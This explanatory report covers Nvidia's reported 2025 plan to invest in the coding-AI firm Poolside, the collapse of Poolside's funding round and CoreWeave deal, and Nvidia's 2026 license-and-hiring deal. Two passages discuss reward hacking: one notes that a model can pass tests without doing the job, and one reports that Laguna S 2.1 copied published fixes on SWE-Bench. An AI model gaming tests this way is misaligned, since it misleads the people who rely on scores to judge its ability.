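# Nvidia's reported commitment of up to $1 billion to Poolside, 2025

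## Poolside and the investment reported in October 2025

Poolside builds AI models for writing software. Its stated aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Nvidia, which designs the processors that most AI companies use to train their models, first invested in Poolside in 2024. On October 30, 2025, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia would invest up to $1 billion more as part of a $2 billion funding round. The round failed within months. In August 2026 the two companies made a different deal. TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* describes its terms: a $6 billion license for Poolside's model-building software, job offers to 109 of its staff, and a $1 billion investment in the remaining company.

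### The company

Jason Warner and Eiso Kant, who met in 2017, founded Poolside in April 2023. Warner had been chief technology officer of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. He incubated the coding assistant Copilot there, according to Poolside's press release for its largest completed round (2024). Kant had already started two code-related companies, source{d} and Athenian. Poolside lists its headquarters as being in the United States, though most of its early staff worked in Europe and some newspapers have called it a Paris company. It had 62 employees in October 2024, according to Sifted's *We have to build a very strong revenue engine* (2024).

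Poolside wanted customers that were large organizations unable to send their code to outside servers. Kant told the World Policy Conference in 2024 that most of the world's software developers work inside big enterprises (JPMorgan alone has 50,000), and that Poolside cared as much about deploying models securely there, and in government, as about making them more capable. Poolside therefore installs its model on the customer's own systems and trains it further on the customer's code, which never leaves the premises. In October 2024 it was testing this with banks, retailers and the defense sector. A year later The American Bazaar described the product simply as coding automation for government and defense.

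Outsiders had little way to judge how good Poolside's models were. In spring 2026, the Financial Times wrote that the company had yet to release one (*Poolside hunts data centre partners after CoreWeave deal falls through*).

### Why Poolside started with code

In *Poolside's journey to AGI*, Warner and Kant set out three steps. Poolside would first help developers write software, then let anyone build software by having the AI lead and the person assist, and finally extend the same abilities to all other fields. The first two steps describe a software business, and AGI comes in only at the third. The case for reaching that step rests on an argument about training, which Wang, Zinov and colleagues, including the founders, explain in a later essay with the same title.

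A language model first learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Wang and colleagues begin their argument with two limits they see in this method. The supply of good, difficult text is finite, and the web mostly holds finished work, such as a published program, without the reasoning and false starts that led to it.

Their remedy is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a score on each attempt. Every attempt is fresh data, so the supply does not run out. The trouble is getting the score. Somebody has to read an essay or a business plan to say whether it is any good, which is slow, and two readers may disagree. With code, a computer can do much of the judging. Poolside calls its method Reinforcement Learning from Code Execution Feedback, and it goes roughly like this:

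1. Poolside trains a base model of its own on text and code.
2. It takes open-source projects, in languages such as Python, Rust, Java and Go, and sets each one up in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that can build the project and run its tests.
3. The model gets a task in one of these projects, such as fixing a bug or extending a feature.
4. The model writes code and the sandbox runs it. The code compiles or it doesn't, it passes the project's tests or fails them, and it runs fast or slowly.
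5. Those results become the score, and training adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

The loop then repeats across millions of coding environments, according to Wang and colleagues. They want agents working on live systems to eventually feed their logs and test results back into training as well.

Research from outside the company supports the part of this that concerns code. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained language models on execution feedback using their own method, and reported gains in writing code in *RLEF*. Their work also makes the idea less exclusive than one of Poolside's backers suggested in 2024, when he said nobody else had proved the approach at scale. Even for code, the score is imperfect, because tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and a model rewarded for passing them may learn to pass them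 without doing the job.

The case for extending the approach from software to everything else is much weaker. Warner and Kant argue that building a large software system takes planning, weighing alternatives and some model of the world, and that a machine that masters these for software will be able to use them for other purposes. They state this as a belief and offer no experiment to support it. Code is also a good place to start because it can be checked automatically, and almost no other field has an equivalent of the compiler that could check a legal brief, for example. Wang and colleagues partly address this by proposing to also spend computing power on having the model try out lines of thought that might explain existing human writing, so that it can practice on that writing too. They present this as a research frontier and give no results.

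Kant made a more modest claim to the World Economic Forum, that software would be the first economically valuable skill in which AI closes the gap with people. If he was right and Poolside could keep up with its competitors, the company might be worth a great deal whether or not coding leads to AGI.

### Safety policy

Warner and Kant's statement describes the abundance they expect from AGI but does not set out a safety policy. Several of Poolside's competitors had published one by then. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve developers with a frontier safety policy, a protocol for keeping the risks of developing and deploying advanced models at an acceptable level. The twelve included OpenAI, Anthropic and Magic, a start-up that, like Poolside, builds coding models. A search found no such policy from Poolside, but it did not cover the company's usage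 policies or its model cards (the technical notes that accompany a model).

Poolside does describe protections for its customers. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, lists access controls, audit trails and installation on the customer's own systems. These keep a bank's code from leaking, but they don't cover what Poolside intends to do if one of its models turns out to be dangerously capable. That is an odd omission for a company that expects its training to produce "superhuman engineering capabilities".

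### Funding up to 2024

Poolside's approach to training was expensive. Warner and Kant believed that a company cannot get far by adjusting someone else's model and has to train its own from scratch, and that more computing power and data solve a large share of the problems.

By the end of 2024 Poolside had raised about $626 million. Redpoint Ventures led a first round of $26 million, Felicis Ventures led a second of $100 million, and Bain Capital Ventures led a third of $500 million, which closed in October 2024. Nvidia took part in the third round, as did the venture arms of Citi, HSBC and eBay, but the press release does not list the amount each invested. Poolside had already used the money to bring 10,000 Nvidia GPUs (the processors used for training) into operation.

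The 2024 round valued Poolside at $3 billion before it had released its first product (Fortune, 2024). Poolside confirmed to Sifted that this was a post-money valuation, which is the agreed value of the business before the investment (the pre-money valuation) plus the new cash. The investors therefore priced the existing business at $2.5 billion. A new investor's share is the investment divided by the post-money valuation, so their $500 million bought a sixth of the company.

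### The terms reported in October 2025

According to Reuters' summary of a Bloomberg report (Bajwa, 2025, *Nvidia to invest up to $1 billion in AI startup Poolside*), Poolside was in discussions to raise $2 billion at a pre-money valuation of $12 billion. Nvidia would initially invest $500 million, and could raise that to $1 billion if Poolside met its fundraising targets. Poolside reportedly already had more than $1 billion in commitments, including roughly $700 million from existing investors. The American Bazaar adds that Magnetar, an investment firm, was in talks to join. Poolside would spend part of the money on Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Chang, in *Nvidia reportedly considers up to US$1 billion investment in AI startup Poolside*.

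Raising the full $2 billion would have made Poolside worth $14 billion post-money, equivalent to $12 billion pre-money. Two weeks before Bloomberg's report, TBPN Digest's *Poolside AI is raising $2B at a $14B valuation* (2025) gave the post-money figure and called it a 4.7-fold rise on 2024. Reuters wrote that the valuation would quadruple, which is the better description because the 4.7 compares $14 billion with $3 billion and so counts the $2 billion of new cash as growth in the business's value.

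At a $14 billion valuation, Nvidia's $1 billion would have bought about 7.1% of the company, and $500 million about 3.6%, in addition to whatever remained of its 2024 stake. A holding of that size would not have given Nvidia control. Existing investors had promised about a third of the round, and Nvidia was also an existing investor. Of the investors named in the reports, only Magnetar appears to be new, and it was still in talks. Existing shareholders have some interest in a high valuation, so their willingness to pay it is weaker evidence of the company's value than a new investor's would be.

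How much money was still missing depends on what the "more than $1 billion" included, which the reports do not make clear. Sacra counts Nvidia's money as part of it. Other reports don't specify, and because Nvidia already held shares, its $500 million could even be part of the $700 million from existing investors. The table below shows the possibilities, and its last two rows treat "more than $1 billion" as exactly $1 billion.

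| What the commitments included | Total with Nvidia's first $500 million | Still missing | Missing after Nvidia's second $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700 million from existing investors, plus Nvidia's $500 million | $1.2 billion | $800 million | $300 million |
| $1 billion from others, with Nvidia's money on top | $1.5 billion | $500 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion in all, with Nvidia's $500 million inside the $700 million | $1 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |

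The middle row seems the least likely. If other investors had already promised $1 billion, Nvidia's full $1 billion would have completed the round, and Poolside would have had little left to raise to meet a fundraising target. The first row fits the reported numbers best, since $700 million and $500 million add up to "more than $1 billion".

### What the condition did

Nvidia's second $500 million was conditional on Poolside meeting targets that nobody has published. The closest description is in *Nvidia is reportedly investing up to $1 billion in Poolside* (Szkutak, 2025), where Nvidia provides the money if Poolside completes the rest of the round. If the rest of the round means the $1 billion that was to come from other investors, then on the first row's figures they had promised $700 million and Poolside needed $300 million more from them. Raising that $300 million would have released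 Nvidia's second $500 million and closed the $2 billion round. Without both amounts, Poolside would have been $800 million short.

The condition was useful to Poolside in persuading hesitant investors, because their money would bring in a larger sum from Nvidia. But if other investors stayed away, Poolside would also lose the second half of Nvidia's commitment when it most needed the money, so a modest shortfall could become a large one.

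The arrangement protected Nvidia from becoming the main backer of a company that had raised too little to carry out its plans, and let it check its judgment against other investors' before doubling its stake. If the second payment was at the same $12 billion valuation, which the reports imply but do not state, Nvidia would also have been buying at the old price after good news had come in. But an outside investor might have concluded that a shareholder who knew Poolside well was unwilling to pay the whole sum until somebody else had paid.

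In September 2025, NVIDIA (2025) announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI brought each gigawatt of Nvidia systems into use. The trigger for OpenAI was building data centers, whereas the trigger for Poolside was whether others would invest, over which it had much less control.

### How firm the commitment was

Nvidia and OpenAI both announced their plan, though it was only a letter of intent, whereas the Poolside terms came from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. TheFly's summary attributes the rise from $500 million to $1 billion to just one of them. The many other articles from that week repeat Bloomberg's report, so they add no evidence. They also differ on how settled the investment was. Reuters wrote that Nvidia "will invest", TheFly wrote that it "plans to", and Chang's headline described it as considering the idea.

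Neither company responded to Reuters that day. The following spring, the Financial Times reported that talks on the $2 billion round had stalled, citing four people familiar with the matter. It described Nvidia's part as "discussions" to invest as much as $1 billion. Poolside and Nvidia both declined to comment.

Neither company appears to have publicly confirmed the $500 million, the condition or the $12 billion price in the 2025 round, and no signed agreement has come to light. The closest either has come is the letter that Poolside sent its investors in August 2026. In the passages that TNW quotes, Poolside acknowledges that it tried to raise $2 billion at the end of 2025 and did not manage it in time, but those passages give no 2025 terms for Nvidia. TNW itself writes that Nvidia had "committed" up to $1 billion in October 2025, which is more than the evidence supports. It is safest to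 describe this as a reported plan to invest, with at least half of the money depending on what other investors did.

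## The chip cluster, the Texas campus and the failure of the round

Poolside wanted the $2 billion largely to pay for computing power. On October 15, 2025, two weeks before Bloomberg reported Nvidia's plan to invest, Poolside announced a partnership with CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips. CoreWeave would rent Poolside a large cluster of GPUs and become the main tenant of a data center campus that Poolside planned to build in Texas.

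### A cluster to rent and a campus to build

The cluster was more urgent than the campus. CoreWeave agreed to provide more than 40,000 GPUs in Nvidia's GB300 systems (CoreWeave, 2025), about four times as many as Poolside had been using and of a newer type. Poolside would pay to train its models on them. It expected the first GPUs in December 2025, according to the founders' announcement, quoted by the American Public Power Association.

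At the Texas campus, called Project Horizon, CoreWeave would have paid rent to Poolside. Poolside had secured 568 acres of ranch land in the Permian Basin, the busiest oil field in the United States, and planned to build a 2-gigawatt data center there in eight phases of 250 megawatts. CoreWeave would lease the first phase for 15 years, with an option on another 500 megawatts. That would make it the anchor tenant, whose long lease gives lenders some confidence that a building will pay for itself. CoreWeave described this role less definitely than its supply of chips, saying that it "will provide" the GPUs but "plans to serve" as tenant.

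CoreWeave must have planned to run the 40,000-GPU cluster somewhere other than the Texas campus, at least at first, though press reports often treat the two as one project. Horizon's first phase was due in late 2026, according to The Real Deal's *Nvidia-backed firms plan massive West Texas AI data center* (2025), about a year after Poolside expected its first GPUs. The sizes don't match either. In an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Poolside's Eiso Kant on securing 40,000 GB300s from CoreWeave* (2025), Kant described 2-megawatt halls holding roughly 1,000 GPUs each. At that density, 40,000 GPUs need about 80 megawatts, less than a third of the first phase's capacity.

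### Kant's case for owning power and buildings

To avoid leasing data-centre space, Poolside planned to own its Texas campus and build its own gas-fired power station, an unusual step for a small software company. Kant said AI companies could get chips and energy more easily than finished buildings with the power connected, which he called "the real physical bottleneck". He told TBPN that a year earlier a company could secure 50 megawatts within six to nine months, but that by October 2025, 250 megawatts required a 15-year lease worth several billion dollars and a wait of 18 to 24 months. Only the largest cloud companies could accept such terms.

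Building beside a natural gas hub would let Poolside generate electricity on site ("behind the meter") instead of waiting for a large grid connection. Factories would make the halls as modules, and trucks would deliver them. Each hall could start work as soon as it had power, while crews installed the next. Poolside could then choose how much of the campus to keep for its own training and how much to rent out. Air Street Press' *Compute, power, intelligence*, which comes from one of Poolside's investors, adds that ownership would protect the company and its customers from swings in cloud prices.

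Kant seems to have been right about where the industry was going. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counts 75 gigawatts of firm orders for on-site power for AI, including about 20 gigawatts ordered in the second quarter of 2026, but warns that an order is still a long way from a working project.

Poolside took on Horizon to avoid a lease it couldn't afford, but it needed a tenant to pay for construction. A 2-gigawatt build would normally cost about $16 billion before any chips, or $8 million per megawatt, according to The Real Deal. At that rate, Horizon's first phase alone would cost about $2 billion, as much as the entire funding round. Kant expected modular construction to be cheaper, and with CoreWeave as a tenant on a 15-year lease, Poolside might have borrowed much of the money. But it would have been asking lenders to pay for the campus while asking shareholders to pay for the cluster,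 and it had yet to release a model.

### What the cluster would have cost

Neither company published a price for the cluster. As an illustration, suppose that CoreWeave charged $3 for each GPU-hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the annual bill would be:

40,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $3 = $1.05 billion

In his interview, Kant valued the use of about 10,000 H200s, an older Nvidia chip, at $150 million to $200 million a year, or $1.71 to $2.28 per GPU-hour. GB300s are faster and would presumably have cost more, so the figures in the first two rows of the table are probably too low.

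| Price per GPU-hour | Basis | 40,000 GPUs for a year | How long $2 billion lasts | How long Nvidia's first $500 million lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.71 | Kant's low figure for H200s | $600 million | 40 months | 10 months |
| $2.28 | Kant's high figure for H200s | $800 million | 30 months | 7.5 months |
| $3.00 | Illustration for GB300s | $1.05 billion | 23 months | Under 6 months |

Even at the lowest price in the table, a year's rent is close to the total Poolside had raised by the end of 2024, and the company had already spent part of that money. Nvidia's first payment would not have covered a year's rent at any of the listed prices. At $3, the full $2 billion would have paid for the cluster for just under two years, leaving nothing for salaries or the Texas campus.

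### The path of the money

If the round had closed, some of Nvidia's investment would probably have come back to it. Nvidia would have bought shares in Poolside, Poolside would have paid rent to CoreWeave, and CoreWeave would have spent part of its income on Nvidia's chips.

The evidence for these links varies. Nvidia's purchase of shares was only a reported plan, while Poolside's payments to CoreWeave rested on an agreement that both companies had announced. CoreWeave documents its dependence on Nvidia in its annual report for 2025, quoted in *Primary documents*, which states that all the GPUs it uses are Nvidia's. It buys many of them inside servers from manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro, which keep some of the money. CoreWeave spends more of it on electricity, staff and interest.

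CoreWeave has to obtain GPUs before it can rent them out, so Nvidia would probably have sold it the chips before Poolside had paid much rent. If so, Nvidia's investment would have helped its own sales mainly by reassuring CoreWeave that Poolside could pay to rent 40,000 GPUs. No published term required Poolside to spend Nvidia's money at CoreWeave, and since the round failed, there is no sign that any of this money reached CoreWeave.

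Nvidia also dealt directly with CoreWeave as a shareholder, supplier and customer. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) describes a contract, running through 2032, under which Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave's customers leave unused. Nvidia said the contract guarantees computing capacity when it is needed. The contract also reduces CoreWeave's potential losses when a customer drops out. It is unknown whether it would have covered Poolside's cluster, and demand was so high that CoreWeave could probably have found another customer anyway.

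On January 26, 2026, CoreWeave (2026) announced that Nvidia had bought another $2 billion of its stock at $87.20 a share, or about 22.9 million shares. CoreWeave's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) lists 525.7 million shares at the end of that month, so the purchase added roughly 4.4% of the company to Nvidia's existing stake. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026) called the purchase the latest example of circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products.

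Nvidia and CoreWeave also planned to use Nvidia's financial strength to help CoreWeave obtain land, power and buildings, according to w.media's *NVIDIA invests US$ 2 billion in CoreWeave* (2026). Kant had wanted Poolside to own all three. Nvidia's $2 billion investment equaled the amount Poolside had just failed to raise, though no evidence connects the two.

### How the round failed

The Financial Times made the collapse public in early April 2026, but the trouble had begun in late 2025. Five people told the newspaper that Poolside could not bring the first cluster of chips online by CoreWeave's deadline, and that the two companies then ended their contract. Four people said Poolside had also struggled to convince potential investors that it could train models as sophisticated as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

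CoreWeave told the newspaper that the two companies had chosen different paths "for their own strategic and timing reasons" and that it remained open to working with Poolside.

According to Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy* (2026), Poolside told shareholders in the August 2026 letter, which The Wall Street Journal saw, that it had six weeks at the end of 2025 to raise $2 billion for a 40,000-GPU cluster due in January. It missed the deadline and lost the cluster. Kwon's Korean report, *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수* (2026), which also relies on the Journal, gives the same sequence.

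These accounts agree that Poolside missed a deadline around the end of 2025 and ended up with neither the cluster nor the money. CoreWeave's mention of "timing" is consistent with this. In the Financial Times' version, Poolside had to bring the cluster online by the deadline, but it is unclear why, since CoreWeave was supposed to supply it. Perhaps Poolside had to find the money, and the newspaper's sources described a late payment as a late cluster. The letter suggests this, but Poolside may also have had obligations that neither company has disclosed.

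It is less clear whether Poolside lost the cluster because the round failed or the round failed because CoreWeave left. In the letter, the missed fundraising came first. Roko's Basilisk's newsletter article *The Data Center That Never Was* puts CoreWeave's departure first, but it cites nothing for that order, and the Financial Times does not report which came first. The letter is better evidence because Poolside knows what happened, though the company had an interest in how the story sounded. Each problem could also have made the other worse. Slow fundraising would have given CoreWeave a reason to look for another customer, and any sign of that would have worried investors. Nvidia's condition would have added to these problems.

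In its letter to shareholders, Poolside attributed the failure mainly to having only six weeks to raise $2 billion. That is a short time, but The Real Deal was already describing the round on October 15. If the window closed at the end of December, investors had at least eleven weeks to consider it. If the window opened in mid-October, it closed around the end of November, before the first GPUs were due. Poolside had also reportedly found more than half of the money by the end of October. The deadline probably stopped the round from succeeding because investors already had doubts, since people who were confident in Poolside might have been able to decide in six weeks.

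Poolside was poorly placed to remove those doubts. Kant had said in the October announcement that, with the GPUs secured, the company could "now demonstrate" its advantages in research, engineering and data. Investors apparently wanted more evidence of those advantages before they paid for the GPUs.

CoreWeave's finances may also have mattered. By December its share price had fallen more than 60% from its 2025 high, according to Roko's Basilisk, amid worries about more than $14 billion of debt and delays at its building sites. These problems might have made CoreWeave less willing to wait for a customer's money, or to promise a start-up 15 years of rent. Its delays might also explain why the GPUs' arrival date was December in the October announcement but January in the letter. This is speculation, and neither company has said that CoreWeave's finances played a part.

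The end of the campus lease is even harder to explain. The letter reportedly ties the $2 billion to the cluster, and the Financial Times treats the cluster and the lease as a single partnership. CoreWeave may have dropped the lease because it doubted that a landlord that had failed to pay for its own GPUs would finish a power station.

### Horizon without CoreWeave

By April 2026 Poolside had split into two companies because its campus and model businesses appeal to different investors. Poolside Infrastructure Company took over the campus, and a separate company kept the models. The model company hoped that opening its models to outside developers by the end of April would revive talks with Nvidia and venture capital firms.

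Poolside had approached Google and other cloud providers about the campus. It hoped Google would back building 400 megawatts, but a person familiar with Google's position told the Financial Times that those talks were no longer active. Someone familiar with Poolside's strategy said the company was still confident that Google or another "stronger and better partner" would step in.

Work at the site has continued slowly. Hoodline's *Remote West Texas AI Fortress Swears It Won’t Drain Fort Stockton Dry* (2026), an AI-assisted local news story, reported that satellite images showed crews leveling the ground in March and that negotiations over tenants and financing were still going on in June. Global Energy Monitor's *Project Horizon power station* lists 250 megawatts of gas turbines as in pre-construction, with a planned start in 2027. The other 1,750 megawatts have only been announced.

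In August Poolside Infrastructure Company (2026) hired a chief financial officer from the energy company Avangrid and described Horizon as a 400-megawatt data center, a fifth of the original plan, although this could be a first stage. The company did not name a tenant. Most recently, in October, the local groundwater board approved two drilling permits for the project, according to the Fort Stockton Pioneer's *Data center water demands take center stage at MPGCD meeting* (2026).

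Other companies want sites like this one. Amazon plans to run a data center on a very large gas plant in the same county (Webb, 2026, *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant*). But the politics of building in Texas may be about to change. Gina Hinojosa, elected governor in November 2026, campaigned on a moratorium on data centers. Within days, CoreWeave's chief executive wrote to her, offering to work on rules for new projects and asking her to let companies finish data centers that already have permits (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave writes to Texas governor-elect on data centres*). Horizon has its drilling permits and some leveled ground, but it is unclear whether these would exempt it from a moratorium.

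## The August 2026 license, hiring and investment deal

Poolside reached an agreement with Nvidia about eight months after it lost the cluster. Newcomer, a newsletter on venture capital, reported the deal on August 20, 2026, based on Poolside's letter to its investors. Bloomberg and The Information then confirmed the deal, according to Forkast. Poolside has not published the letter, but it is better evidence than any available for the 2025 terms.

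### The terms

Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for a license to Model Factory, the software Poolside uses to build its models. Poolside still owns the software and can license it to others because Nvidia's license is non-exclusive. Nvidia would also offer jobs to 109 Poolside employees and buy $1 billion of Poolside's shares at a pre-money valuation of $12 billion. The three founders (Warner, Kant and Margarida Garcia, who worked on operations) stay with Poolside. TNW reports that Poolside intends to pass the $6 billion on to its investors by the end of 2027.

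Bloomberg's account adds that the $12 billion does not include the license fee, according to 杨, in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权，另投10亿美元并吸纳百余名员工*.

| | Reported in October 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's purchase of shares | $500 million, rising to $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Condition | Poolside meets its fundraising targets | None reported |
| Pre-money valuation | $12 billion | $12 billion, without the license fee |
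| Money from other investors | About $1 billion | None reported |
| Share of Poolside that $1 billion buys | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| License | None | $6 billion, non-exclusive |
| Job offers from Nvidia | None | 109 |
| Main use of the money | Computing power | $6 billion to investors, $1 billion undisclosed |

The 7.7% assumes that Nvidia is the only new investor, which makes the post-money valuation $13 billion.

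Six-sevenths of the $7 billion in the 2026 deal goes to Poolside's shareholders, whereas all the money in the 2025 deal would have stayed in the company, mostly to pay for training. The license fee alone would return more than nine times the roughly $626 million that shareholders had put in by the end of 2024. The price is modest for Nvidia, which reported net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter to October 25, 2026, and at that rate earns $7 billion in about ten days. Nvidia had also spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in nine months (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*).

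Latent Space, a newsletter and podcast for AI engineers, quotes the founders' explanation in the letter of why Poolside did not use Nvidia's money to keep training models. They believed that 10,000 to 20,000 GB300s would have been enough to rival the best models of the day, but that the following year's models would need a cluster "far more than an order of magnitude larger". Taken literally, that means well over 100,000 GPUs. At an illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour, 100,000 GPUs cost about $2.6 billion a year, so Nvidia's $1 billion would have paid for them for less than five months. The founders add that data-center space and computing contracts were as hard to get as the money.

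### What Model Factory does

Before a lab trains a large model it runs many smaller experiments to choose the data and the design, and its researchers can lose a lot of time setting these up and waiting for GPUs. Poolside's *The Model Factory* says that experiments which once took weeks to schedule now run in under an hour. The company's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how:

1. A researcher writes the whole experiment as code, including the data and the settings, and the system gives it a unique ID.
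2. A scheduler finds GPUs for it in under a minute. When a more important job needs them, the scheduler stops individual jobs instead of clearing whole machines. Other software restarts training runs that crash.
3. The system records what went into each run and what came out, so a researcher can trace a piece of training text back to the document it came from.
4. If a change works, the team adds it to the next large model by switching a setting, because research and production share the same code.

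AI agents use the system too. They design and run experiments, watch training runs and analyze the results.

Poolside developed its first two Laguna models this way. It trained the larger one, M.1, then reconsidered the design before building the smaller XS.2. It tested four changes to the design and training method on an even smaller model. One was a form of attention (the mechanism that relates each word to earlier ones) that needs less computation because three-quarters of the layers use only the last 512 tokens, or pieces of words. Poolside then added each change to XS.2 as a new setting. It released XS.2 five weeks after starting to train it.

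Much of the system adapts open-source software. Poolside started its training library from TorchTitan and made more than 2,200 changes to it. Poolside built its own scheduler, but it runs on top of Kubernetes and FoundationDB. Nvidia could have assembled many of the same parts itself, but it could not easily have found the integration elsewhere, or people who know why each change to TorchTitan was made.

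### What Laguna achieved

All the Laguna models are mixtures of experts, so only a small part of the network processes each token. M.1 has 225.8 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active at a time. XS.2 has 33.4 billion, with 3 billion active. Poolside then released XS 2.1, which is the same size as XS.2 and matched M.1 on one coding benchmark. Next came Laguna S 2.1, which attracted the most attention of these models.

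Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1*, published on July 21, 2026, compares the model with open-weight and closed models. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests models on long tasks completed through a computer's command line. SWE-Bench Multilingual tests them on fixing real software in several programming languages, and DeepSWE uses longer jobs that are hard to solve partially. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

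| Model | Parameters (active) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Multilingual | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna S 2.1 | 118 billion (8 billion) | 70.2 | 78.5 | 40.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion (12 billion) | 38.6 | – | – |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55 billion) | 56.4 | 67.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 64.0 | 76.2 | 9.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion (50 billion) | 88.3 | – | 69.0 |
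| Claude Fable 5 | Undisclosed | 88.0 | – | 70.0 |

S 2.1 was far behind the best models, including Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China, but it did very well for its size. With about a fifth of the parameters, it beat Nvidia's largest listed Nemotron on all three benchmarks where Poolside gives scores for both models (the third, Toolathlon Verified, is not in the table). It also solved nearly twice as many Terminal-Bench tasks as the Nemotron of its own size.

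As training went on, Poolside's checks flagged more than half of the model's attempts at SWE-Bench tasks as possible cheating, because the model had searched the web, found the published fix and copied it. After Poolside told the model not to use solutions it found online, the rate fell below 2%. As the company points out, a programmer would want an assistant to look for an existing fix, but the habit makes an automatically scored benchmark useless as a measure of skill.

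Training S 2.1 was cheap by industry standards. Poolside began training it on 4,096 Nvidia H200 GPUs on May 22, 2026, and released it 60 days later. If all those GPUs had run for the whole period, they would have used 5.9 million GPU-hours, which would cost between $10 million and $13 million at the $1.71 to $2.28 per hour that Kant's figures imply. This estimate leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and any other chips, but it is tiny compared with a $6 billion license. Nvidia also did not need a license to get the model, because anyone can download S 2.1 for free.

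### What Nvidia gets for Nemotron

So Nvidia was presumably paying for the ability to make more models like it, at a larger scale. Financial News' *NVIDIA Bets 10 Trillion Won on Open AI Push* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the Poolside developers who accept Nvidia's offers are to work on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open-weight models, and probably on its largest model. TNW reports that Nvidia is working toward an open model with a trillion parameters.

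The two companies seem well matched, since Poolside had a fast team but too few chips, and Nvidia has the chips and a model family that trailed Laguna at coding.

Poolside's speed is less certain to carry over. The models it released quickly were fairly small. Training was unstable for M.1, the biggest, and the team had to investigate the problems before it built XS.2. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes jobs on roughly 10,000 processors, and a trillion-parameter Nemotron may need considerably more. Laguna's results are also mostly in coding, while Nemotron has to be useful for other tasks as well.

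Nvidia has not explained why the license costs $6 billion rather than, say, $1 billion, and Amir Efrati of The Information wrote that the reason for the fee's size was unclear to him.

### What a $12 billion valuation can mean

The valuation is even harder to explain than the fee. If it excludes the $6 billion, Poolside's existing shareholders would receive $6 billion in cash and keep shares worth $12 billion on paper. That total of $18 billion is 50% more than the valuation at which Poolside had failed to complete its funding round a few months earlier, even though most of the people who build its models may be leaving.

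If the $12 billion did include the fee, the remaining business would be worth $6 billion before Nvidia's investment and $7 billion after it. Nvidia's new 7.7% would be worth about $540 million once the $6 billion had been paid out, and Nvidia would recover its full $1 billion only if its new shares also received their part of the payout. If Bloomberg's account is right, it rules this out.

In December 2025, Nvidia paid the AI chip designer Groq about $20 billion for a license and much of its staff. In August 2026, investors valued what was left of Groq at $3.5 billion, about a sixth of that fee. What is left of Poolside is supposedly worth twice the fee in its own deal, but at Groq's ratio it would be worth about $1 billion. Poolside's founders are staying, whereas Groq lost its founder. That ought to make Poolside worth more, but it would have to add a great deal of value to explain the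 difference.

Some investors seem to use a lower number. In a podcast discussion summarized by SaaStr (2026), Harry Stebbings, a Poolside shareholder, said his seed investment returned about 15 times his money, and the speakers called the deal a "$9B outcome" without explaining the figure. If the $9 billion includes the license fee, $3 billion is left for everything else, which is a quarter of the official valuation.

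Poolside still has Nvidia's $1 billion, its founders, its customers in government and defense, and the right to sell more licenses to Model Factory. Two more licenses at Nvidia's price would cover the $12 billion. However, another buyer would probably also want the engineers who run the system, and Nvidia has already made them offers. The data center campus belongs to a separate company, and it is unclear whether the valuation includes any interest in it.

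The founders told investors they were "not ready to share" their new plan, but their letter contains some hints. They predict that open-weight models will turn human-level ability into a commodity, and that software and accounting will become low-margin businesses. They expect more lasting value in problems that need real-world experiments, such as curing cancer, where more intelligence doesn't help without new laboratory results. This is a striking change for a company that began with code because a computer can check it without a laboratory. The plan may be good, but it is hard to see how anyone outside the company could value it at $12 billion.

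The most likely explanation for the $12 billion valuation is that the two sides negotiated it as part of a package. Nvidia was negotiating the fee and the share price at the same time with the same people, and may have cared mainly about the total. A high share price cost Nvidia little. At a $6 billion valuation, its $1 billion would have bought 14.3% of Poolside instead of 7.7%. The existing shareholders gave up less of the company and could say that the 2025 price had held, though no other investor appears to have tested it.

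### Acquisition or acquihire

According to the letter, the deal is "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire". An acquihire is the purchase of a company mainly for its staff.

The first half of that is correct in the ordinary legal sense. Poolside still exists and owns its software, and Nvidia's new shares are a small minority stake. The contract may give Nvidia a board seat or a veto over a later sale, but there is no report of either.

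The second half is much less convincing. Kant told the Latent Space podcast in July that fewer than 70 people had built the model, and that engineering and research together had fewer than 115 people, including himself. Nvidia made offers to 109 people. If those offers all went to engineers and researchers, as seems likely, they covered about 95% of the technical staff. Divided equally among them, $6 billion is about $55 million each.

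The deal differs from a usual acquihire in two ways. The buyer normally wants the founders most, but here they stay behind, which is why Latent Space called it a reverse version of the kind of deal in which executives leave and the company remains. Nvidia also gets working software that may save it a lot of time. Still, it seems very unlikely that Nvidia would have paid anything like $6 billion for Model Factory without the job offers, because much of the software builds on free tools and depends on the people who maintain it. "Acquihire" therefore fairly describes most of what Nvidia bought. It is unclear how many of the 109 people offered jobs have accepted.

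### When US law requires notification

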